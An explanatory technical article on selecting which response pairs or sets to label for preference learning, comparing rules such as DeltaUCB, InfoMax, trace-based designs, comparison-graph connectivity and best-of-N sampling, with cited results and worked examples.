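Two proposed rules favour pairs with a large gap in reward. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest difference between the highest plausible reward for one response and the lowest plausible reward for the other. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two random sets of plausible rewards for the responses, then pairs the best response in one set with the worst in the other. Another rule, InfoMax, selects the pair whose outcome the reward model predicts least precisely.

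For each rule, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The third column shows the average gain across four benchmarks. RewardBench 2 tests reward models.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
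| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Best-versus-worst by the judge's scores | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large Qwen model over a small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For DPO, choosing pairs by their predicted gap worked at least as well as pairing the best output with the worst, and it needed a fifteenth of the judgements. With these two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Choosing the least predictable pair was worse than choosing at random.

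The reward models depended less on the gap. Choosing pairs at random worked fairly close to as well as the best rules, and the fixed pair of Qwen models, which did best for DPO, did worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this poor result to a lack of diversity, since all the responses came from the same two models.

Differences between the studies could explain why one favours small margins and the other large predicted gaps. Yang and colleagues sampled all eight responses from one model, so most pairs were probably similar in quality, and that model's implicit reward poorly predicted the judge's ratings. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 models of very different ability and a reward model that they kept improving, so a large predicted gap was much more likely to reflect a real difference in quality. InfoMax also isn't the same as choosing the smallest margin,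 because a reward model can predict with high confidence that two responses are equally good.

Active selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, where the model generates new responses throughout training. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit margin. It gave little or no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection did clearly better for two of the three models (85.1% against 66.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, and 85.5% against 78.5% for Llama-3.2-3B).

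The rule also lengthened each cycle of selection and training from 9 seconds to 181. Its clearest benefit was stability. In some settings, a few of the runs with random selection lost much of their accuracy on standard benchmarks, while the runs with active selection didn't.

This is weaker evidence against active selection in general than the title suggests. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. That rule selected the pairs with the largest implicit margins, which Yang and colleagues had found to be the worst choice. But the result does show that random pairs can compete with active selection, so a developer should compare any more elaborate method with random pairs before adopting it.

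### Choosing pairs to improve the final model

The D-optimal rule is designed to make the reward model's weights accurate, but some errors in those weights don't affect what the final language model writes. In their paper proposing to label only some pairs from a large pool, Han and colleagues derive a rule that accounts for this.

A method for selecting pairs can be described as a design D, which gives each possible pair of outputs for the same prompt a probability of being drawn. The developer draws n pairs from D, has them labelled and trains a model on them with DPO. The best design produces the model with the highest expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

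Two matrices determine how good a design is. The first, Σ_D, describes what the model can learn from the selected pairs. For each pair, let g be the gradient of the implicit reward difference with respect to the model's parameters. In a model with linear features, g is β times the feature difference. Σ_D is the average of ggᵀ over the pairs the design selects.

The second matrix, I, describes what the model needs to learn. In the linear case, it measures how much the features vary among the best policy's outputs. If those outputs are all equally warm, an error in the weight on warmth does no harm.

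The criterion combines them into one number, which the developer should make as small as possible:

tr(I Σ_D†)

Here † is a form of inverse that ignores directions that comparisons can't measure, such as a constant added to all rewards for a prompt, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the linear case, the criterion is proportional to the average remaining uncertainty about the difference in reward between two outputs drawn from the best policy for the same prompt.

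Under the best policy calculated earlier for the seven outputs, A and B are much more likely than E and G. As a result, uncertainty about the difference between A and B counts about 3,000 times as much as uncertainty about the difference between E and G. This supports the decision to leave the unacceptable outputs unranked, at least when the model already produces good outputs most of the time.

Han and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best policy. With enough labels, the shortfall is very likely to be at most

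C₁ · tr(I Σ_D†) / n

and no method of learning from the same kind of data can bring the average shortfall below

C₂ · tr(I Σ_D†) / n

where the average covers a range of possible best policies, and so does the trace in this second bound. C₁ and C₂ are constants that don't depend on n. Because the same expression appears in both bounds, a design that halves it is worth about as much as twice the number of labels.

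However, the constants can hide large differences between pairs, because Σ_D contains the feature differences but not the factor p(1 − p). The proof uses only the upper bound of 0.25 on this factor and limits on the size of the rewards. If every output has its own score, A–G and C–D therefore contribute equally to Σ_D, although a label of C–D contains 58 times as much information. Omitting the factor is convenient before labelling, when p is still unknown, but the criterion then addresses only the feature side of the conflict between uncertain outcomes and different features.

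The criterion also depends on the best policy, which is unknown. Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to it. They prove that the resulting design is worse than the ideal one by at most a constant factor that depends on the distance between the two policies. In the example, the reference policy gives all seven outputs the same probability, so the difference between E and G would count as much as the difference between A and B. The replacement works best when the reference model already has roughly the right preferences.

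### Tests on film reviews and dialogues

In simulations that matched the theory, Han and colleagues found that the design based on the reference policy did almost as well as the ideal one, and both needed fewer labels than uniform sampling. Drawing outputs in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did poorly, so the outputs a model produces most often are not necessarily the best ones to compare.

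They then trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. To test the selection of prompts, they generated two continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting pairs. To test the selection of outputs to compare, they generated eight continuations for each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. They used the model's internal representation of the last token as features.

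A sentiment classifier measured the reward. In both tests, training on the selected pairs gave a higher reward at the same distance from the reference policy. The researchers repeated the first test 30 times and the second 80 times with newly generated data, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample.

A larger test used Anthropic's dialogues and the language model Pythia-2.8B, with 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs selected (80,400 or 96,480). GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The models trained on the selected pairs won more often at both selection sizes and at all three sampling temperatures (settings that control how varied the answers are).

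The baselines in these experiments were weak. Han and colleagues compared their selection with taking the first 175 pairs, the first two continuations or the first 80,400 dialogues, which is close to random selection. Random pairs can be hard to beat, but the experiments don't show whether the criterion is better than D-optimal selection or choosing the pairs with the smallest margin, both of which also take little computation.

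The dialogue experiment also tests a slightly different decision from the one the theory describes. Anthropic's annotators had already labelled every pair, and each prompt had only two answers. The selection didn't use the labels, because ggᵀ is the same whichever answer won. The experiment therefore imitates a developer choosing which prompts to pay annotators to label, but it doesn't test choosing two outputs from a large pool.

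### Choosing which outputs to rank together

When annotators rank several outputs at once, the developer chooses which outputs to show them, not individual pairs. Ranking A, B and G together produces the pairs A–B, A–G and B–G, whether or not all three are useful.

The number of possible sets grows very quickly with the size of the set. From 200 outputs, a developer can form 19,900 pairs but about 2.3 trillion sets of seven. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) extends D-optimal selection to these larger sets, assuming that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Even fast methods would have to examine every possible set at each step, so the paper's algorithm searches only a random sample of them each time.

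In a simpler version of the problem, the lists of outputs are fixed, for example one list per prompt, and the only choice is which lists people should rank. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) addresses this version. The goal is to order the items in every list correctly, including lists nobody has ranked.

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the most informative sets contain outputs that each have a reasonable chance of being ranked first. When an annotator compares B, C and D, those chances are 51%, 31% and 19%, so the annotator's first choice is informative. With A, F and G, the annotator picks A first 98% of the time, and nearly all the information comes from the order of F and G. A set with a wide range of quality can therefore provide little information about the good outputs.

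The number of judgements needed also depends on how many outputs the annotator ranks each time. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) presents algorithms for finding a nearly correct order of n items from repeated judgements of small sets. If the annotator names only the best item in each set, the number of judgements that guarantees such an order grows in proportion to n · ln(n), and larger sets don't reduce it. If the annotator orders the top m items, the number falls by a factor of m. Ranking the best four outputs instead of naming only the best would then require about a quarter as many judgements, though each would take longer.

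With a threshold for acceptability, m depends on how many outputs the annotator accepts, which may be none, so the developer can't fix it in advance. If a reward model can predict roughly which outputs are acceptable, the developer can use it to include several in every set. To learn from the order among the good outputs, the developer should choose ones close enough in predicted reward that the annotator's ranking is uncertain, but not near-copies of each other.

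## Covering the range between the best and the worst output

A set of pairs can leave out some outputs even if each pair is informative. A comparison graph shows these gaps. It has one point for each output and a line between any two outputs that are paired.

A full ranking of the seven outputs gives a graph with all 21 lines. The partial ranking gives 18, because no lines join E, F and G to each other. Pairing the best output with every other gives a star of six lines centred on A. Best-versus-worst pairing gives a single line from A to one of the failures and leaves the other five outputs unconnected.

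*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) assumes throughout that the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any output to any other. Otherwise the labels can't determine the rewards. For example, if the only line joins A and G, adding 10 to D's reward changes none of the predictions.

### How well a graph determines the rewards

Some connected graphs determine the rewards more accurately than others. Shah and colleagues measure this with the graph's Laplacian matrix. Its diagonal holds the share of comparisons that include each output, and every other entry is minus the share of comparisons between two particular outputs. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is zero if the graph is disconnected. For n independent labels on d outputs, the expected squared error of the estimated rewards is at most

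C · d / (λ₂ · n)

where C doesn't depend on the graph. Doubling λ₂ therefore lowers this limit as much as doubling the number of labels. The table gives λ₂ for the example, with the labels spread evenly over the lines.

| Pairs | Lines | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of a full ranking | 21 | 0.33 |
| Cross-group pairs only | 12 | 0.25 |
| All pairs of the partial ranking | 18 | 0.22 |
| Best against every other | 6 | 0.17 |
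| Neighbours in rank | 6 | 0.05 |
| Best-versus-worst | 1 | 0 |

Pairing neighbours in rank does much worse than the star with the same number of lines, because errors add up along the path from A to G, which passes through B, C and D. The cross-group pairs alone do slightly better than all 18 pairs, because E, F and G each get a larger share of the labels.

These values are only a rough guide for partial rankings. Shah and colleagues assume that the developer fixes the pairs in advance and that the labels are independent, but pairs from one ranking satisfy neither condition. Like the trace criterion for choosing pairs, λ₂ does not account for how uncertain each label is.

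Since real reward models don't learn a separate score for each output, Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity for any class of reward models. In the form they use in a later paper, it is the smallest possible value of

average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training pairs / average of (Δf − Δg)² over the test pairs

Here f and g are any two reward functions the model could learn, and Δf is the difference between the scores f gives the two outputs in a pair. If two functions nearly agree on the training pairs but differ widely on the test pairs, the labels provide little evidence about which is right, and connectivity is low. When every output has its own score and all test pairs are equally likely, the measure is equivalent to λ₂.

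In an experiment with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected outputs from very poor to very good. Both extremes reduced connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected outputs to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the reward gaps were already large.

Their measurements on four real datasets fit this pattern loosely. In units of 0.0001, connectivity to the UltraFeedback test pairs was 15.1 for SHP, 9.0 for UltraFeedback's own training data, 3.3 for HH-RLHF and 0.9 for PKU-SafeRLHF. SHP had both high connectivity and good accuracy, but PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

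### The reward that best-of-N pairs teach

Many developers sample N outputs for a prompt, take the best as the chosen output and use one of the others as the rejected output. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume the annotator always identifies the best output.

The calculation is simplest if the developer doesn't reject one of the same N outputs but draws the rejected output separately from the base distribution, meaning the model or mixture of models that generates the outputs. The chance of a pair with y chosen and y′ rejected is then proportional to P_best(y) · P_base(y′), where P_best(y) is the chance that y is the best of N. The chance of the reverse pair is proportional to P_best(y′) · P_base(y). The ratio of the two gives the odds of y over y′ in the data, and the Bradley–Terry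 model sets these odds to e^(r(y) − r(y′)). The learned reward is therefore

r(y) = log [P_best(y) / P_base(y)] + a constant for the prompt

To find P_best, let F(y) be the chance that a random output is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it is strictly worse. Output y is the best of N if all N outputs are no better than y and at least one of them is y itself. If no two outputs have the same hidden reward, this gives

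P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Suppose A to G are again the only possible outputs and are equally likely, and the developer samples four at a time, with repeats allowed. For A, P_best is 1 − (6/7)⁴ = 0.460. Dividing by 1/7 gives 3.22, whose logarithm is 1.17. The values for the other outputs are calculated in the same way, with the constant set to zero.

| Output | Hidden reward | Chance of being the best of four | Learned reward |
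|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 46.0% | 1.17 |
| B | 2.0 | 27.9% | 0.67 |
| C | 1.5 | 15.4% | 0.07 |
| D | 1.0 | 7.3% | −0.67 |
| E | −0.5 | 2.7% | −1.66 |
| F | −1.0 | 0.6% | −3.13 |
| G | −2.5 | 0.04% | −5.84 |

The learned rewards are in the right order, but their spacing depends only on the outputs' ranks and how often the model produces them. Any other seven hidden rewards in the same order would give the same learned rewards. The gap between A and B shrinks from 1.0 in hidden reward to 0.50 in learned reward, while the gap between F and G grows from 1.5 to 2.71.

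This spacing carries over to the language model. If the reference policy is also the base distribution and β is 1, the optimal policy for the learned reward gives each output a probability exactly equal to its chance of being the best of four samples. Training then teaches the model to answer as if it had sampled four outputs and kept the best, regardless of how much the outputs actually differ in quality.

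### What changes when both outputs come from the same set

With separate draws, the rejected output is sometimes better than the chosen one. For instance, the best of four might be C while the separate draw produces A. Such reversals make up about 16% of the example's pairs, excluding pairs that contain the same output twice. They keep the learned rewards finite, because the reward model must predict that G occasionally beats A.

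In practice, developers usually take both outputs from the same set of N, so the chosen one is always better. The loss then keeps falling as the model widens the gaps, and the formula no longer gives the exact reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula is still a good approximation when N is large, for reward models whose scores have a fixed limit. If the developer picks the rejected output at random from the others, the average squared error in the gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1).

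For best-versus-worst pairs, the matching formula divides P_best by an output's chance of being the worst of N, and the error shrinks exponentially. With seven outputs and N = 4, the learned reward becomes 7.01 for A, 0 for D and −7.01 for G. This formula, too, is exact only if the developer draws the best and the worst from separate sets.

The theoretical results on margins, connectivity and accuracy also concern separately drawn pairs. The evidence that the same trade-off holds for the usual pairs comes mainly from experiments.

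### Wider margins but fewer comparisons

When the developer draws the rejected output from the base distribution, the gap in learned reward between y and y′, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, is

N · log [F(y) / F(y′)] + a term that stays bounded as N grows

The margin between C and D is 0.25 for N = 2, 0.75 for N = 4 and 3.55 for N = 16. When the margin is wider, the order stays correct under larger errors, so the reward model can learn it from fewer pairs.

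But as N grows, the same output is more often the best one. The next table shows how this changes the comparison graph. The best and worst outputs come from the same set, while the random rejected output comes from a separate draw.

| N | Best against random: pairs with A | Best against random: pairs with D | Best-versus-worst: A–G pairs | Best-versus-worst: pairs with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 29% | 5% | 29% |
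| 4 | 55% | 23% | 18% | 15% |
| 16 | 93% | 17% | 83% | 0.03% |

Pairing the best output with a random one turns the graph into a star around A. D still appears in one pair in six, but almost always against A, so the data contain little direct evidence on whether D is better than C or E. Pairing the best with the worst reduces the graph to nearly a single line between A and G. At N = 16, only about one pair in 3,900 includes D, so the reward model has to infer D's score from other outputs.

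In this example, connectivity falls far more with best-versus-worst pairs than with random rejected outputs. As N rises from 2 to 16, λ₂ falls from 0.33 to less than 0.001 for best-versus-worst pairs, but only from 0.21 to 0.17 with random rejected outputs. Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small in N even with random rejected outputs, but their upper bound for that case contains a term that doesn't shrink as N grows, which is consistent with the star in the example.

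### How many outputs to sample

In their accuracy guarantee for separately drawn pairs, the error term is proportional to

complexity / (N² × connectivity)

where the complexity term falls as the number of pairs grows. With few pairs, the wider margins from a large N help most. With many pairs, the error is already small and the benefit of wider margins fades.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on the 16 artificial items, drawing the rejected outputs separately. A large N gave the best accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs its lead over N = 8 reached 10%.

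They then generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, selected the chosen and rejected responses and also labelled the test pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger N therefore needed a quarter as many training pairs but twice as many generated responses (32,768 rather than 16,384).

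On UltraFeedback, a small N caught up with a large one but never overtook it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less because the test pairs didn't cover all possible responses evenly. Pairing the best response with the worst did better than pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many. The broad pattern also held for responses from three other models.

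They conclude that developers should use a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generation is the main cost. The first recommendation depends on what counts as a label. A simple tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N outputs, because each comparison eliminates only one. The maximum they give, log₂ N rounded up, is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 therefore takes 15 comparisons, and the 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with N = 2. A large N saves annotators' time only if they can pick out the best output quickly, which is more plausible for images than for long answers.

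The experiments also test only the reward model, not the language model that a developer would train with it. Connectivity doesn't obviously explain why rejecting an output two standard deviations below the mean works better in DPO, because that rule also keeps only a narrow range of comparisons.

### Adding outputs between the ones that matter

Increasing N widens all the margins. A developer who wants to separate particular kinds of outputs can instead change the base distribution, for example by sampling from another model or filtering the outputs before the annotator sees them.

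Pukdee and colleagues define the between mass of two outputs as the share of the base distribution that falls between them in quality. They calculate it as F(y) − F(y′), where y is the better output, and this includes y itself. The greater the between mass, the faster the margin grows with N. An output in between helps because it is often better than the worse output and often worse than the better one, so it reduces the worse output's chance of being the best of N more than the better one's.

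Suppose the model could also produce three outputs with quality between C and D, and all ten outputs were equally likely. With N = 4, the margin between C and D would grow from 0.75 to 2.27, so the data would favour C in 91% of pairs of C and D instead of 68%. However, the margin between A and B would shrink from 0.50 to 0.33, because between mass is a share of a fixed total.

When the rejected output comes from the base distribution, the same probability mass between two outputs also adds more to the margin if the outputs are poor. F and G are neighbours, as are A and B, but each extra sample increases the margin by about log(2/1) = 0.69 for F and G and by only log(7/6) = 0.15 for A and B.

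The quality level at which to add outputs depends on the task. For safety, Pukdee and colleagues recommend including many mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. For reasoning, they recommend solutions that are nearly correct, and for general instructions, responses spread widely from medium to high quality.

They tested these recommendations by increasing or reducing the share of responses in a band 30 percentiles wide, such as the lowest 30% of scores. For each version, they trained a reward model on only 512 pairs and averaged the results over ten runs. They set N = 4 and picked the rejected response at random from the other responses.

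| Dataset | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring or fewer low-scoring responses |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Fewer medium-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | Fewer responses concentrated in the medium-to-high range | More responses concentrated in that range |

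The safety result supports the idea most clearly. On GSM8K, the original responses scored around 25, while the wrong answers in the test pairs averaged 15 and the right ones 25. Adding more high-scoring responses therefore did little to cover the range between 15 and 25, which fits the theory. The GSM8K test set is less natural, though. Each pair contained a random correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, and Pukdee and colleagues kept only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher, because the scoring model often rated wrong answers above right ones.

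On UltraFeedback, the theory predicts that a wider spread will help. Scores were only slightly more concentrated in the worst version than in the best, and Pukdee and colleagues describe this evidence as weaker. A developer can use between mass to choose which distributions to try, but should still test them on the comparisons that matter for the application.

### Can a reward model order failures that nobody compared?

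The comparison graph of the partial ranking is connected, but every path between any two of E, F and G passes through an acceptable output. A single judgement contains no evidence about the order of these three.

Many judgements of the same or similar outputs can indirectly reveal which of two outputs is better, even if nobody compared them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, E beats D in 18% of comparisons, while G beats D in only 3%. A reward model can learn from this difference that E is better than G. For models of this kind, Shah and colleagues' bound implies that the estimated rewards approach the true ones as the number of labels grows, provided the comparison graph is connected.

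The inference holds only if the size of a reward gap affects how often the better output wins. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a model in which the better output wins with the same probability in every pair. Under that model, E, F and G lose to D equally often, so even unlimited labels on the 18 pairs would be consistent with all six orders of the failures. For a star, the order of all six outputs around the centre would remain unknown.

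Pananjady and colleagues also show that randomly assigning the outputs to positions in the graph largely removes this problem for many graphs. In the acceptability format, the annotator's judgments determine the positions, so the outputs without direct comparisons are always the ones the annotator considers worst.

Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds, indirect comparisons give little information about the difference in reward between E and G. Eight cross-group pairs compare E or G with an acceptable output. If the rewards of A to D are known, one independent label on each of these pairs together gives at most 0.052 units of Fisher information about that difference. A single direct comparison of E and G gives 0.105, about twice as much. The cross-group labels contribute so little because G almost always loses.

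The order is recoverable because annotators make mistakes and disagree about the threshold. Suppose each annotator independently accepts an output with probability σ(r), which is 38% for E and 8% for G. If a developer draws the chosen outputs from those that annotators accepted and the rejected outputs from those they rejected, the learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one, as Pukdee and colleagues show for any two such sources. With enough data, the cross-group pairs would then recover the exact reward difference of 2.0 between E and G. If every annotator always rejected both, the pairs would contain no information about their order.

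### Why the order of failures might matter

Suppose a weak starting policy produces an unacceptable output 96% of the time, and the developer samples four outputs per prompt during reinforcement learning. For 85% of prompts, all four outputs will be failures. Unless the reward model can rank these failures, most prompts provide no reliable signal, and training may even favour the worse ones. The trace criterion gives little weight to differences among failures because it assumes the policy rarely fails, but this policy usually fails at the start of training.

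However, a reward model can apply what it has learned about failures on other prompts. For example, an annotator may accept an answer to another prompt that has a milder form of the fault that made G unacceptable. Such shared features link outputs indirectly, which the graph for a single prompt doesn't show. These links are most useful when failures on different prompts are similar, and least useful when annotators always reject a given kind of failure.

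The safety test on PKU-SafeRLHF gives some indirect support for comparing poor outputs with one another. In the version with more low-scoring responses, about 68% of responses came from the lowest 30%, which implies that about 22% of the training pairs compared two of these responses, up from less than 1% originally. Accuracy improved, but many of these responses may have been acceptable. The change also made cross-group comparisons more varied, and the test doesn't show whether this variety or the pairs of low-scoring responses helped.

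*Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) tests training on pairs of wrong answers. On a shortest-path problem, for example, one wrong answer can be closer to the correct length than another. The approach did not help consistently on SciBench (science problems) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions), where the researchers had no comparable measure of how wrong an answer was. Alternatives to DPO were also sensitive to noise and would have needed further tuning. Ranking wrong answers therefore seems most worthwhile when annotators have a clear standard for which answer is less wrong.

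If a model fails on most prompts, a developer could ask annotators to rank its failures on a small random sample of prompts and check whether the reward model ranks them in the same order. If the rankings often differ, comparisons among failures are probably worth paying for until the model fails less often.
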